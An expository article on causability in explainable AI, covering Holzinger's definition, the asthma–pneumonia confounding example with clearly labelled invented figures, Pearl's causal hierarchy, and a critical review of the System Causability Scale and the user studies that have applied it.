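# Causability: whether explanations of AI systems give people causal understanding, and how to measure it

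## What causability means and how it differs from explainability

Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a particular person causal understanding in a particular setting. Causal understanding here means the ability to say correctly what would and would not change if someone altered something. The term "causability" comes from explainable artificial intelligence, a field that develops methods for showing how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to distinguish what a person learns from what a system displays. Explainability, as the paper uses the word, is a property of the system: the system shows which parts of its input or workings contributed to an output.

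The distinction matters more for today's systems than for early ones. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for identifying the bacteria behind severe infections, drew logical inferences over symbols that people could read, and it could provide a trace of its steps. A deep neural network learns from examples by adjusting the weights of its connections, and it provides no such trace. The usual remedy is to add a method that highlights, for example, the pixels of an image that counted most towards a diagnosis. A pathologist may still be unable to tell from those pixels what caused what, and this may vary from one pathologist to the next.

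### The pneumonia model

A well-known medical case predates the term. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned readable rules, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

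Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, yet the rule matched the records. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk about the episode, reports the project doctors' explanation that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and that hospitals then treat them aggressively as high-risk patients, possibly in intensive care. That treatment pushed their death rate below that of other patients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The team declined to use them on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns like this they had learned.

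Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to one of the project's data sets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They fitted a model that adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each xⱼ is one of 46 inputs such as age or heart rate, and each fⱼ is a curve that a reader can inspect. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs that affect the score jointly. The asthma term was negative again. Because the model is a sum, anyone can see exactly how asthma changes the score, and can delete the term or redraw it with the opposite sign.

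Suppose a hospital has 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of whom have asthma, and gives each patient either intensive or ordinary care.

| Invented figures | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 die (5%) | 25 of 100 die (25%) | 70 of 1,000 die (7%) |
| No asthma | 2 of 100 die (2%) | 108 of 900 die (12%) | 110 of 1,000 die (11%) |
| Both groups | 47 of 1,000 die (4.7%) | 133 of 1,000 die (13.3%) | 180 of 2,000 die (9%) |

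Under both ordinary and intensive care, patients with asthma die more often than patients without it. Overall, they die less often because nine in ten of them get intensive care. A model whose only input is asthma therefore subtracts about 0.5 from the log odds of death for patients who have it. "Asthma lowers the score" is a true explanation of that model, but a doctor who concluded from it that asthmatic patients were safe with ordinary care would expose them to a 25% risk of death.

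None of the real model's 46 inputs recorded the treatment a patient later received, so an explanation limited to those inputs could not have included intensive care. The doctors added that detail from their own knowledge.

### The definition and its source in usability

Holzinger and colleagues define causability as the extent to which explaining a statement to a human expert produces a "specified level" of causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified ...". A statement here is any claim about a case, whether from a person or a machine, such as a diagnosis or a risk score.

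The definition of causability follows the wording of the standard definition of usability. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a system, product or service, and ends with the same phrase about effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and context. The 1998 edition, which Userfocus quotes, has the same ending but covers only products. Holzinger and colleagues replaced the product with an explanation and the user's goals with causal understanding. They intended causability to measure the quality of explanations, as usability measures the quality of use.

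Part of the ISO definition changed when it was applied to explanations. ISO defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Applied strictly, this would mean the accuracy and completeness of what the doctor understands after reading the explanation. Holzinger and colleagues define it more loosely, as whether the explanation describes the statement in adequate detail, which one can judge from the explanation alone. A detailed plot of the asthma term might meet that standard even if the doctor who studied it drew the wrong conclusion about whom to admit.

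The 2019 paper's definition of efficiency is close to ISO's. ISO relates the resources spent to the results achieved, and the paper requires minimal time and effort. ISO defines satisfaction as the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet that user's needs and expectations, while the 2019 paper defines it as how satisfactory the explanation was for making the decision. A short, confident explanation may satisfy a reader but mislead them, and the paper's definition of causability has no rule for weighing satisfaction against effectiveness. The System Causability Scale, a later questionnaire by the same authors, relies on users' own answers to all such questions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) still used it.

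The definition applies the word "specified" to both the level of understanding and the context of use. ISO defines a context of use as a combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. For the pneumonia model, one context might be an emergency doctor with a few minutes to decide on an admission, and another might be an engineer checking the model for faults over a week. Each needs a different level of understanding, which someone has to set beforehand because the definition does not. In 2019, Holzinger and colleagues considered only explanations between peers, like those physicians give each other in medical reports, and left out teaching and scientific explanation in the strict sense.

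### The machine's model and the doctor's model

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) widened "human expert" in the definition to "user" and made the definition part of a more general scheme, in which any statement by a human or a machine depends on representations of the case, prior knowledge and context, written as s = f(r, k, c). For the pneumonia model, the representation is a row of 46 values, the knowledge is the fitted curves embedded in the algorithm, and the context is the technical environment in which the program runs. For a doctor, the representation is the patient in the room, the knowledge is years of training (much of it tacit), and the context is the physical surroundings of the decision.

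Machines and people each base their statements on a model of the facts. Ideally the two models would coincide and both would match the truth. Holzinger and colleagues point out that in medical diagnosis the truth is not always well defined, and that most machine models rest on correlation, while people try to model mechanisms. In this scheme, explainability highlights parts of the machine's representations and model without reference to the human model, whereas causability does refer to the human model. Measuring the causability of a machine's explanation therefore requires either a machine model that is itself causal or a mapping between the machine's model and the human's.

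Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, compares this mapping to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. Holzinger adds that a good mapping does not guarantee understanding, which also depends on the person's prior knowledge and expectations. In the pneumonia case, the mapping fails at treatment, which is part of the doctor's model but has no counterpart in the machine's.

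To show how much a human model contains, the 2019 paper presents an experienced pathologist's explanation of a diagnosis from liver tissue. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis, an inflamed fatty liver, with mild scarring and an appearance typical of alcohol damage. The pathologist listed about a dozen findings. Fat had affected an estimated 30% of the tissue. Swollen cells near the centre of the lobules, the liver's small structural units, contained characteristic inclusions, and white blood cells surrounded most of these swollen cells. Some findings were normal, such as the preserved architecture of the lobules.

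A request for the general procedure produced a much longer list, which covers inspection with the naked eye and then at low to high magnification, and gives the possible values of each feature. For instance, lobular architecture may be preserved, disturbed by scarring or cell death, or destroyed by cirrhosis or tumours.

Even this diagnosis leaves most of its causal content unwritten. According to Holzinger and colleagues, the features bear on a diagnosis with different weights and through causal relations the expert has learned through training and experience. The written diagnosis suggests a cause chiefly in its final note, "History of alcohol abuse?", which concerns the patient's life rather than the slide. A heatmap of the same slide could mark every swollen cell and contain nothing about drinking. Holzinger and colleagues assume that an explanation of a human statement can always refer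 back to a human model, but they also concede that experts often cannot explain their decisions. The human side of the mapping may therefore be harder to write down than the scheme suggests.

### Whose property, and causes of what

Holzinger and colleagues call causability "a property of a person" in their abstract, and explainability a property of a system. But they define causability as a measure of an explanation, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a measure of the usability of a human-machine interface. Holzinger kept both ideas in 2021, describing causability as a property of human intelligence and as encompassing measurements of heatmap quality.

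The ISO usability standard describes usability as an outcome of interaction and "not an attribute of a product", although a product's attributes can contribute to it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) similarly distinguishes understandability, a property of the explanation, from understanding, a mental outcome in the user. Causability makes most sense as a relation among an explanation, a person and a setting. The statement that asthma lowers the score may have high causability for a lung specialist who immediately thinks of intensive care, but very low causability for a hospital administrator. A causability score for an explanation method therefore means little unless we know whose understanding it describes.

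The definition also doesn't specify whether the causes are those of the model's output or those of the real event that the model predicts. An input or internal step is a cause in the model if changing it would change the output, and a factor is a cause in the world if changing it would change the event. For example, asthma causes a lower score in the pneumonia model, but intensive care kept asthmatic patients alive in the hospital. The 2019 paper supports either reading. It calls for medical professionals to understand how and why a machine reached a decision, which concerns the model, but the causal questions it lists include whether a treatment will cure the patient.

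Later writers have had to choose whether causal understanding concerns causes in the model or causes in the world. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe the aim as a causal understanding of why certain features contributed to a specific prediction, which puts the causes in the model. But they also fault most existing methods for relying on spurious correlations instead of cause and effect, a complaint that fits causes in the world better. A method that correctly reports that the asthma entry lowers the score has found a real cause in the model, even if the correlation in the hospital's records is misleading.

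Two kinds of explanation are common in this literature, and both describe the model. One is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to a prediction, such as −0.5 for asthma. LIME, one of the most widely cited methods, computes these scores by making many slightly altered copies of a case, running the original model on them and fitting a simple model to the results.

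A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Chou and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that the algorithm would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had exceeded $15,000.

The pneumonia model of 2015 shows exactly how each input affects its predictions, but Caruana and colleagues still warn readers against interpreting it causally. The model rests on correlation, and the curves for some inputs would change if one added or removed other inputs and retrained it. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the predicted risk. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they could not confirm this from the model, and they call for further investigation before anyone edits the terms.

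An engineer repairing the model needs to understand causes in the model, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to understand causes in the world. Evidence that an explanation helped someone understand one kind of cause is not evidence that it helped them understand the other.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Two terms, causal graph and confounder, help explain exactly where the asthma advice goes wrong. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The graph for the invented hospital has an arrow from asthma to intensive care, because doctors send asthmatic patients there, and one from intensive care to death, because intensive care makes death less likely. A third arrow runs directly from asthma to death, because asthma itself makes death more likely. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither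 affects the other. Asthma confounds intensive care and death because it influences both. Intensive care does not confound asthma and death, because it lies on a path from one to the other.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls these levels seeing, doing and imagining. A question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. Holzinger and colleagues build on this scheme, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) examine it in detail in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

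**Seeing** is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. Among the invented patients who received ordinary care, 13.3% died, so P(death | ordinary care) = 13.3%. Likewise, P(death | asthma) = 7%. The pneumonia model is correct at this level, which is the level it works at.

**Doing** has the formula P(y | do(x), z), the probability of y given that we set X to x ourselves and then observe z. This setting from outside is an intervention. On the graph, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the procedure, one removes every arrow that leads into X, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. If the hospital gave everyone ordinary care, the arrow from asthma to care would disappear. Assuming that asthma is the only common cause of care and death, Pearl's adjustment formula yields the result from the recorded data:

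P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of the confounder

If all the patients received ordinary care, 25% of those with asthma and 12% of those without it would die. Half the patients have asthma, so the overall death rate would be 18.5%. The records show only 13.3% for ordinary care because most of the patients who received it did not have asthma. For a patient known to have asthma, the admitting doctor needs P(death | do(ordinary care), asthma), which is 25%.

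The calculation also shows that asthma does lower the risk of death in the invented hospital, as long as the staff treat it as dangerous. If someone without asthma acquired it before catching pneumonia, the staff would probably send that person to intensive care, and the risk would fall from 11% to 7%. The advice still fails because a doctor who follows it changes the patient's care, which is what lowered the risk.

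The formula for **imagining** is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. It concerns what would have happened in cases whose outcome we already know. An example is how many of the 855 invented patients with asthma who had intensive care and survived would have died under ordinary care. Holzinger and colleagues mistakenly swap cause and effect in their general version of the question, but their example, whether it was the treatment that cured the patient, is correct.

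Even perfect knowledge of interventions does not answer this question. Of the 900 asthmatic patients, 45 died in intensive care, and 225 would have died under ordinary care. If those 45 would have died either way, then 180 of the 855 survivors, or 21%, would have died under ordinary care. If all 45 would have lived under ordinary care, then 225 of the survivors, or 26%, would have died under it. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how the treatment works in individual patients, which is why Pearl puts such questions at the top of his causal hierarchy.

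James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that an explanation is causal if it enables people to answer questions of this sort. Such an explanation shows what the outcome depends on, so a person can say what would have happened if the explaining factors had been different. The imagined change has to be a clean intervention, one that affects the outcome only through the factor it sets. Moving a patient out of intensive care on the day the hospital runs out of antibiotics is not a clean intervention, because the shortage could also affect the outcome.

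The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* compares Woodward's account with rivals, some of which require more. Philosophers who tie explanation to mechanisms hold that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug brings recovery without showing how. By that standard, a doctor would also have to know how intensive care keeps asthmatic patients alive. Woodward's standard is easier to turn into a test because an examiner can mark answers to what-if questions.

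For the pneumonia model, an examiner might ask how the predicted risk would change if a clerk deleted the asthma entry from a patient's record, or if the doctor moved the patient to an ordinary ward. Deleting the entry raises the prediction, but moving the patient doesn't change it because the model has no input for care. The examiner would therefore have to ask separately how the move would affect the patient. Someone who has read only that asthma lowers the score could answer the question about the deleted entry correctly and still choose the ordinary ward.

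## Questionnaires that ask users whether they understood the causes

A questionnaire about a doctor's own impressions doesn't require an examiner to prepare what-if questions and know the right answers. The best-known questionnaire for causability is the System Causability Scale (SCS), which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020. Users work with a system's explanations and then rate ten statements about them. Holzinger and colleagues wanted a quick way to tell whether an explanation, or the interface that presents it, suits its purpose. They say the scale measures the user's perception of an explanation's usefulness, "including cause aspects".

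### The ten statements

Users rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). As an illustration, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, an established calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. Its inputs are sex, age, smoking, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure.

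| Item | Statement, in paraphrase | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data covered all the relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail when I wanted to | 5 |
| 4 | I needed no help to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
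| 6 | I could use the explanations together with what I already know | 3 |
| 7 | I noticed no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations | 3 |
| 9 | I needed no further references, such as medical guidelines | 4 |
| 10 | I got the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The SCS score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, the highest possible sum. The doctor's ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43/50 = 0.86.

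Only items 1 and 5 mention causes, and together they supply at most 10 of the 50 points. A user who strongly disagrees with both and strongly agrees with the other eight scores (2 × 1 + 8 × 5)/50 = 0.84. This user reports having learned nothing about causality but scores almost as high as the doctor. The other eight items cover matters such as clarity, consistency and speed, which belong to the efficiency and satisfaction parts of the definition of causability. An explanation with no causal content could do equally well on them.

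Item 1 also leads users who know little to give higher ratings, because users can judge the data only against the causes they already know about. A lung specialist who noticed that the pneumonia model had no input for treatment would give a low rating, while a hospital administrator who had never thought about treatment might give a 5.

Item 5 leaves open whether the user has understood causes in the model or in the world. After reading an explanation, one doctor might correctly conclude that the entry for blood-pressure treatment raises the score, and another might wrongly conclude that the drugs damage the heart. Both could sincerely answer "strongly agree". Holzinger and colleagues do not report which kind of cause the Ottawa doctor had in mind, or what explanations accompanied the tool's estimates.

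### Scoring and the borrowed benchmark

Holzinger and colleagues modelled the SCS on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Like the SCS, Brooke's scale has ten statements with five possible answers each, but it alternates favourable statements ("easy to use") with unfavourable ones ("unnecessarily complex"). Researchers score it by subtracting 1 from the rating of each favourable statement, subtracting the rating of each unfavourable statement from 5, and multiplying the sum of the ten results by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100.

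The alternation offsets some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Someone who answers "agree" to all ten usability statements gets 3 points for each favourable one and 1 point for each unfavourable one, for a score of (15 + 5) × 2.5 = 50, the middle of the scale. On the SCS, the same person would score 40/50 = 0.8, because agreement always counts in the explanation's favour.

Items 4, 7 and 9 of the SCS are not reversed, although they contain the word "not". Users who needed help must disagree with a statement that they did not need it. The paper's table of ratings adds to the confusion by labelling item 4 "Need teacher/support" and item 9 "Needs references", so someone who rated the labels instead of the full statements would give the opposite answers.

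The two scales also have different zero points. The lowest SCS rating is 1, so the total cannot fall below 10 and the score runs from 0.2 to 1. If m is the mean answer, with 5 always the most favourable, then:

SCS = 10m / 50 = m / 5

Usability score = 2.5 × (10m − 10) = 25(m − 1)

| Mean answer | SCS | Usability scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least favourable) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 (all neutral) | 0.60 | 50 |
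| 3.40 | 0.68 | 60 |
| 3.72 | 0.74 | 68 |
| 4.30 (the Framingham doctor) | 0.86 | 82.5 |
| 5 (most favourable) | 1.00 | 100 |

Holzinger and colleagues mention that a score of 68 is about average on the usability scale. That score requires a mean answer of 3.72, which would give 0.74 on the SCS. At least one research team has instead treated 0.68 as average on the SCS, but that score requires a mean answer of only 3.40, which would give a below-average 60 on the usability scale. Even 0.74 is based on how people rate the usability of products, so an average for the SCS would have to come from a large collection of SCS scores.

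Adding up the answers also assumes that the answer options are evenly spaced. Holzinger and colleagues concede that they may not be, since the difference in feeling between "strongly disagree" and "disagree" need not match the difference between "neutral" and "agree". In the total, a high rating for speed can also offset a low one for causality.

### Has anyone validated the scale?

Researchers can validate a questionnaire by asking experts whether the items suit the purpose, checking whether people give similar answers some weeks later, and comparing the scores with an independent measure of the same thing. The 2020 paper contains only the one doctor's ratings and an announcement that a medical evaluation study was in progress.

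Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, went further when they translated the scale into Italian. Two bilingual experts translated the items independently, a third person translated the agreed version back into English, and the scale's main developer corrected the result. Fifteen experts then classified each item as necessary, useful or unnecessary. For each item, the researchers calculated

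content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where n is the number of experts who called the item necessary and N is the total number of experts. The ratio is 1 if all of them did and 0 if half did.

For 15 experts, the researchers set the minimum ratio at 0.49. They dropped item 8, about how quickly most people would learn, which scored only 0.08. Of the nine remaining items, item 5, about causality, had the lowest ratio, at 0.55. No split of 15 votes gives exactly 0.55. Eleven votes give 0.47, which is below the minimum, and twelve give 0.60, so the scale's main causal item seems to have passed narrowly.

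The experts also rated each item's simplicity, transparency and relevance. Based on these results, the researchers reworded items 1, 3 and 5, which include both causal items. Five students then thought aloud while answering the nine items, and their comments led to only minor changes. The Italian score is the sum of the item ratings divided by 45. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether people's answers stay stable over time. They recommend using the scale cautiously and leave that test to later studies.

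Other researchers disagree about how far to rely on the SCS. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, calls it "structured and validated" and presents it as a model for other instruments. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) says that the SCS and the usability scale were designed for brevity rather than "absolute validity". *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) objects that the SCS was validated only in one small medical pilot study.

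The critics have the better case. In the Italian study, experts considered most of the items appropriate and a few students could understand them, but this does not show that people with high scores understand causes better than people with low scores. Showing that would require testing what people can correctly predict.

### A cancer tool rated by its potential users

*Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* (Alabi, Almangush and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers of a medical tool used the SCS to evaluate it. The tool is a web page that uses a neural network to predict whether early-stage tongue cancer will return in the mouth or neck. The developers had trained the network on patients from five Finnish university hospitals and tested it on patients from a cancer centre in Brazil.

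Alabi and colleagues invited 16 people who had recently published on machine learning in head and neck cancer, and 11 replied. Five were cancer researchers, three were machine-learning researchers, and the others were a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon. The paper reports an average SCS score of 0.74, but the published answers add up to 404 of 550 possible points, which is closer to 0.73.

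The developers adapted several statements to their tool. Their version of item 5 specifies "cause and effect regarding recurrence of cancer", which makes clear that it refers to causes in the world. Five of the 11 respondents agreed or strongly agreed with it, four were neutral and two disagreed. Its mean was 3.36, compared with 4.00 for the items about needing no support and about how quickly most people would learn. The other causal item, item 1, had the same mean as item 5, as did item 9, and no item scored lower.

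These ratings are hard to interpret because the network predicts recurrence from patterns in past cases. If five respondents felt that its predictions had taught them what makes cancer return, they may have mistaken correlations for causes, as a reader of the pneumonia model's asthma rule might. Or they may have recognised risk factors they already knew to be causal. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

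Alabi and colleagues nonetheless propose using the overall score to decide whether a tool needs changes. If a tool scores between 0.5 and 0.7, they recommend either redesigning it or revisiting the machine learning, and if it scores below 0.5, they recommend doing both. They did not derive these thresholds from data. A panel that answered "neutral" to every question would give a tool 0.6, which is low enough for them to recommend changes.

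### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* combines the SCS with records of what people did. Its two studies used concept bottleneck models. These are neural networks that first estimate whether named features, or concepts, are present, and then make a prediction from those estimates. For a photograph of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Users could change a concept's value with a slider, and the model immediately updated its prediction.

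The researchers call this an intervention, and it is also an intervention in the causal sense. It lets people discover causes in the model for themselves, but not causes in the world, because moving the slider for "plaque" doesn't change the patient's skin.

The expert study had 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant classified ten images as either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model offered a second opinion and classified 70% of the images correctly. All participants saw the model's concepts and could use the sliders, and half also saw heatmaps of the image.

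Participants were right 78.3% of the time. Those with heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time and those without 75.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group (p = 0.09). The seven who used the sliders did about as well (78.6%) as the five who did not (78.0%).

Agreement with the model varied more. Participants chose the model's diagnosis on 81.8% of the images where they left the sliders alone, and its original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they moved one. The model was right 70% of the time, so the researchers conclude that participants trusted it too much when they didn't intervene, and that intervening brought their trust closer to the model's accuracy. But participants chose when to intervene, and they may have moved the sliders on images where they already doubted the model, which would produce the same difference.

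Only 14 of the 93 slider interventions changed the diagnosis, which suggests that the model gave little weight to the concepts that the doctors considered important. Changing a concept to its correct value also rarely made the diagnosis more accurate. The researchers take this as a sign that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts.

The experts' overall SCS score was 0.68, which corresponds to a mean answer of 3.4, somewhat above neutral. The researchers call this an average response, but they took that benchmark from a usability scale, and it doesn't apply to the SCS. The causality item averaged 3.00, tied with the item about inconsistencies for the lowest of the ten. It averaged 3.33 among those who had used the sliders and 2.60 among those who had not. A difference in this direction would be expected if experimenting with a model teaches people about its causes, but the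 published averages imply that there were only 11 respondents, six in one group and five in the other.

The second study was larger and, unlike the first, included people who received no explanation. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. They played the first game without help, and in the other 14 a model suggested a move based on the cards. Half the players had an accurate model, which suggested the best move 98.9% of the time in testing. The other half had a model that the researchers deliberately made worse, which did so 81.3% of the time. Within each half, one group saw only the suggested move, a second group also saw the concepts (such as the value of the player's hand), a third group also had sliders, and a fourth group had sliders and heatmaps.

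Seeing the model's concepts as well as its suggestion helped players choose the best move. They did so 91.0% of the time with the accurate model, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the worse model, the rates were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement across both models was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Players who saw the concepts also agreed with the model more often, at 84.5% compared with 79.8% for the accurate model and 73.9% compared with 70.4% for the worse one.

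The sliders increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve players' choice of moves overall (p = 0.27). Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had intervened and 77.1% of the others. With the accurate model, players who used the sliders did slightly worse than those who had sliders and ignored them (83.8% against 86.6%). With the worse model, slider users did better (84.3% against 75.7%). The researchers warn that interventions can lead people to trust a model too much.

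All the Blackjack groups had SCS scores of 0.70 or more. Players who saw the accurate model's concepts without sliders had the highest score, 0.78, and also chose the best moves most often. But players who saw only the accurate model's suggestions, with no explanation, scored 0.74, a difference of two points out of 50.

The players without explanations could rate only the suggested moves, so they may have rated how helpful or sensible the advice seemed. The researchers suggest that the groups' scores are so similar because each player saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. Either way, a score of 0.74 does not show that explanations contributed anything, and neither does the 0.74 that Alabi and colleagues reported without a comparison group.

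On the causality item alone, the Blackjack groups that received explanations gave slightly higher ratings than those that didn't. The dermatology experts had both concepts and sliders, but their ratings were about as low as those of the Blackjack players who received no explanation. Expertise may make people more demanding, since dermatologists know how much there is to understand about a skin lesion, while the rules of Blackjack are simple.

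### Medical students and generated rationales

Researchers who borrow from the SCS can also leave out its causal items. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) left them out when they evaluated EviGen, a system that predicts a medical outcome from years of a patient's records and explains the prediction in writing. EviGen first selects the passages that contributed most to the prediction and scores each one's contribution. A language model then writes a rationale that quotes these passages, and a second model flags steps that look unreliable.

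Seven medical students rated three kinds of explanation for the same 20 patients: EviGen's full rationale, an ordinary free-form explanation from a language model, and the selected passages with their scores but no narrative. The questionnaire had 30 items from several established scales. Four came from the SCS, and none of them is about causes.

| Mean rating, 1 to 5 | EviGen | Free-form | Passages only |
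|---|---|---|---|
| Understood in the context of my work (SCS) | 4.43 | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| Needed no support (SCS) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Could use with my own knowledge (SCS) | 4.43 | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| Most people would learn quickly (SCS) | 4.14 | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| Understand how the system arrives at its output (another scale) | 2.71 | 2.43 | 2.14 |

Six of the seven students preferred EviGen. The students rated its explanations 4.43 for being understandable in context, but only 2.71 for whether they understood how the system produced its recommendations, scores or alerts. Readers can evidently follow an explanation and still feel unsure what caused the output. The four SCS items alone would not have shown this difference.

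EviGen's rationales also combine both kinds of cause. A published example about a child's risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) lists premature birth with a contribution of +0.2847, which is a fact about the model, and its text attributes the higher risk to altered brain development, which is a claim about the world. In the version that predicts death within a year of leaving hospital, the instructions require the language model to give medical reasoning that points in the same direction as the contribution score, to stay general, and not to infer mechanisms beyond the evidence. Under the same instructions, a language model explaining the pneumonia model's asthma term would still have to connect asthma with a lower risk of death.

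The students had no access to the patients' records, so they had to assume that the predictions were correct and the quotations genuine. Li and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and are preparing a larger one with licensed clinicians. Their questionnaire measured readers' impressions of the three formats, so the causal items may have seemed unnecessary.

### The case for a quick questionnaire

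The SCS takes a few minutes, works for almost any system and does not need an answer key. Few development teams could prepare an answer key after every change to an interface, but they can ask users to rate ten statements. Low ratings on individual items point to faults worth fixing. If most users needed help or noticed contradictions, they probably didn't learn much about causes. The definition of causability also includes satisfaction, which only users can report.

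Researchers can also use the scale to guide interviews. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven healthcare professionals assign simulated patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or their homes during an imaginary pandemic. A software agent advised them, shared the decision-making with them or made the decisions alone, and explained itself in each case. After each round, the professionals filled in a lightly adapted SCS, and the interviewer used their answers to choose follow-up questions. The researchers did not intend the questionnaires to be used without the interviews.

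In the interviews, all seven professionals said the explanations were useful in retrospect, but they had hardly read them during the task because they felt pressed for time. "All that text took too much time to read," one said. In the round where the agent decided alone, those who had read some explanations gave the causality item an average of 3.67, yet all seven felt they had learned more from watching the agent's decisions. Ratings collected afterwards can therefore reflect approval of explanations that people barely used.

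### Other questionnaires

Several other instruments measure related impressions. Attanasio and Mortezapour mention a 2021 survey by Donghee Shin, which used the SCS to study how explainability and causability affect people's perception, trust and acceptance of an algorithm. Such a survey can show whether people who feel they understand an algorithm also tend to trust it, but not whether that feeling or that trust is justified.

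Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale to measure how satisfied people are with an explanation. It has eight items, each with five possible answers. Wijekoon and colleagues say it was validated more thoroughly than the SCS, including through expert reviews and pilot studies.

Wijekoon and colleagues built the XEQ scale for sessions in which a user receives several explanations, for example from a chatbot. They began with 40 items, including all ten from the SCS, and reduced them to 32 by merging and rewording. Thirteen experts in explainable AI, two of whom specialised in causality, rated how relevant the 32 items were, and 18 remained. The final scale includes the timeliness item from the SCS almost word for word, but none of its 18 items mentions causes.

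The researchers then tested the XEQ scale on 238 people, who each saw either a good session or a deliberately poor one, whose explanations were less varied and matched the user's needs less well. The good sessions averaged about 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones about 58. People's answers were highly consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 out of a maximum of 1). When 35 students answered again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76.

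The SCS lacks these kinds of evidence. They show that the XEQ scale can distinguish a good session from a poor one and gives fairly stable results. The XEQ scale does not measure whether people learned what causes what.

In *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) kept causes in their questionnaire and scored them separately. They studied explanations of events in business processes, such as why a loan application took so long. Their scale has three items for each of six qualities: completeness, soundness, causability, clarity, compactness and comprehensibility. They define causability more narrowly than Holzinger and colleagues, as whether the explanation gives the reasons the event occurred, so the causes are in the world, or at least in the company's process.

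To check that the items measured distinct qualities, the researchers asked 15 people to sort them into categories, five at a time, and reworded unclear items between rounds. The sorters put the three causability items in the right category 81% of the time but the comprehensibility items only 47% of the time, so they found comprehensibility harder to separate from the other qualities.

Fahland and colleagues then had 49 people rate explanations from a language model. They varied the information the model received about the process, in some cases including a causal graph derived from the company's event logs. They also checked the explanations and gave participants a correct account to judge them against.

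The added information made the explanations seem more faithful to what had happened, but also harder to understand. The researchers could see both effects because they scored fidelity and interpretability separately. In a single total score, such as the SCS total, the gain and the loss would have partly cancelled out.

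## Tests of whether users can predict what changes a model's output

People can rate an explanation highly without learning anything from it. A simulation test checks what they learned by comparing a model's real outputs with their predictions for inputs they haven't seen before. The name comes from the idea that people who understand a model can run it in their heads. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim outlined two versions of the test in 2017. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, developed them into a procedure that separates the effect of an explanation from anything else that might help users predict the output.

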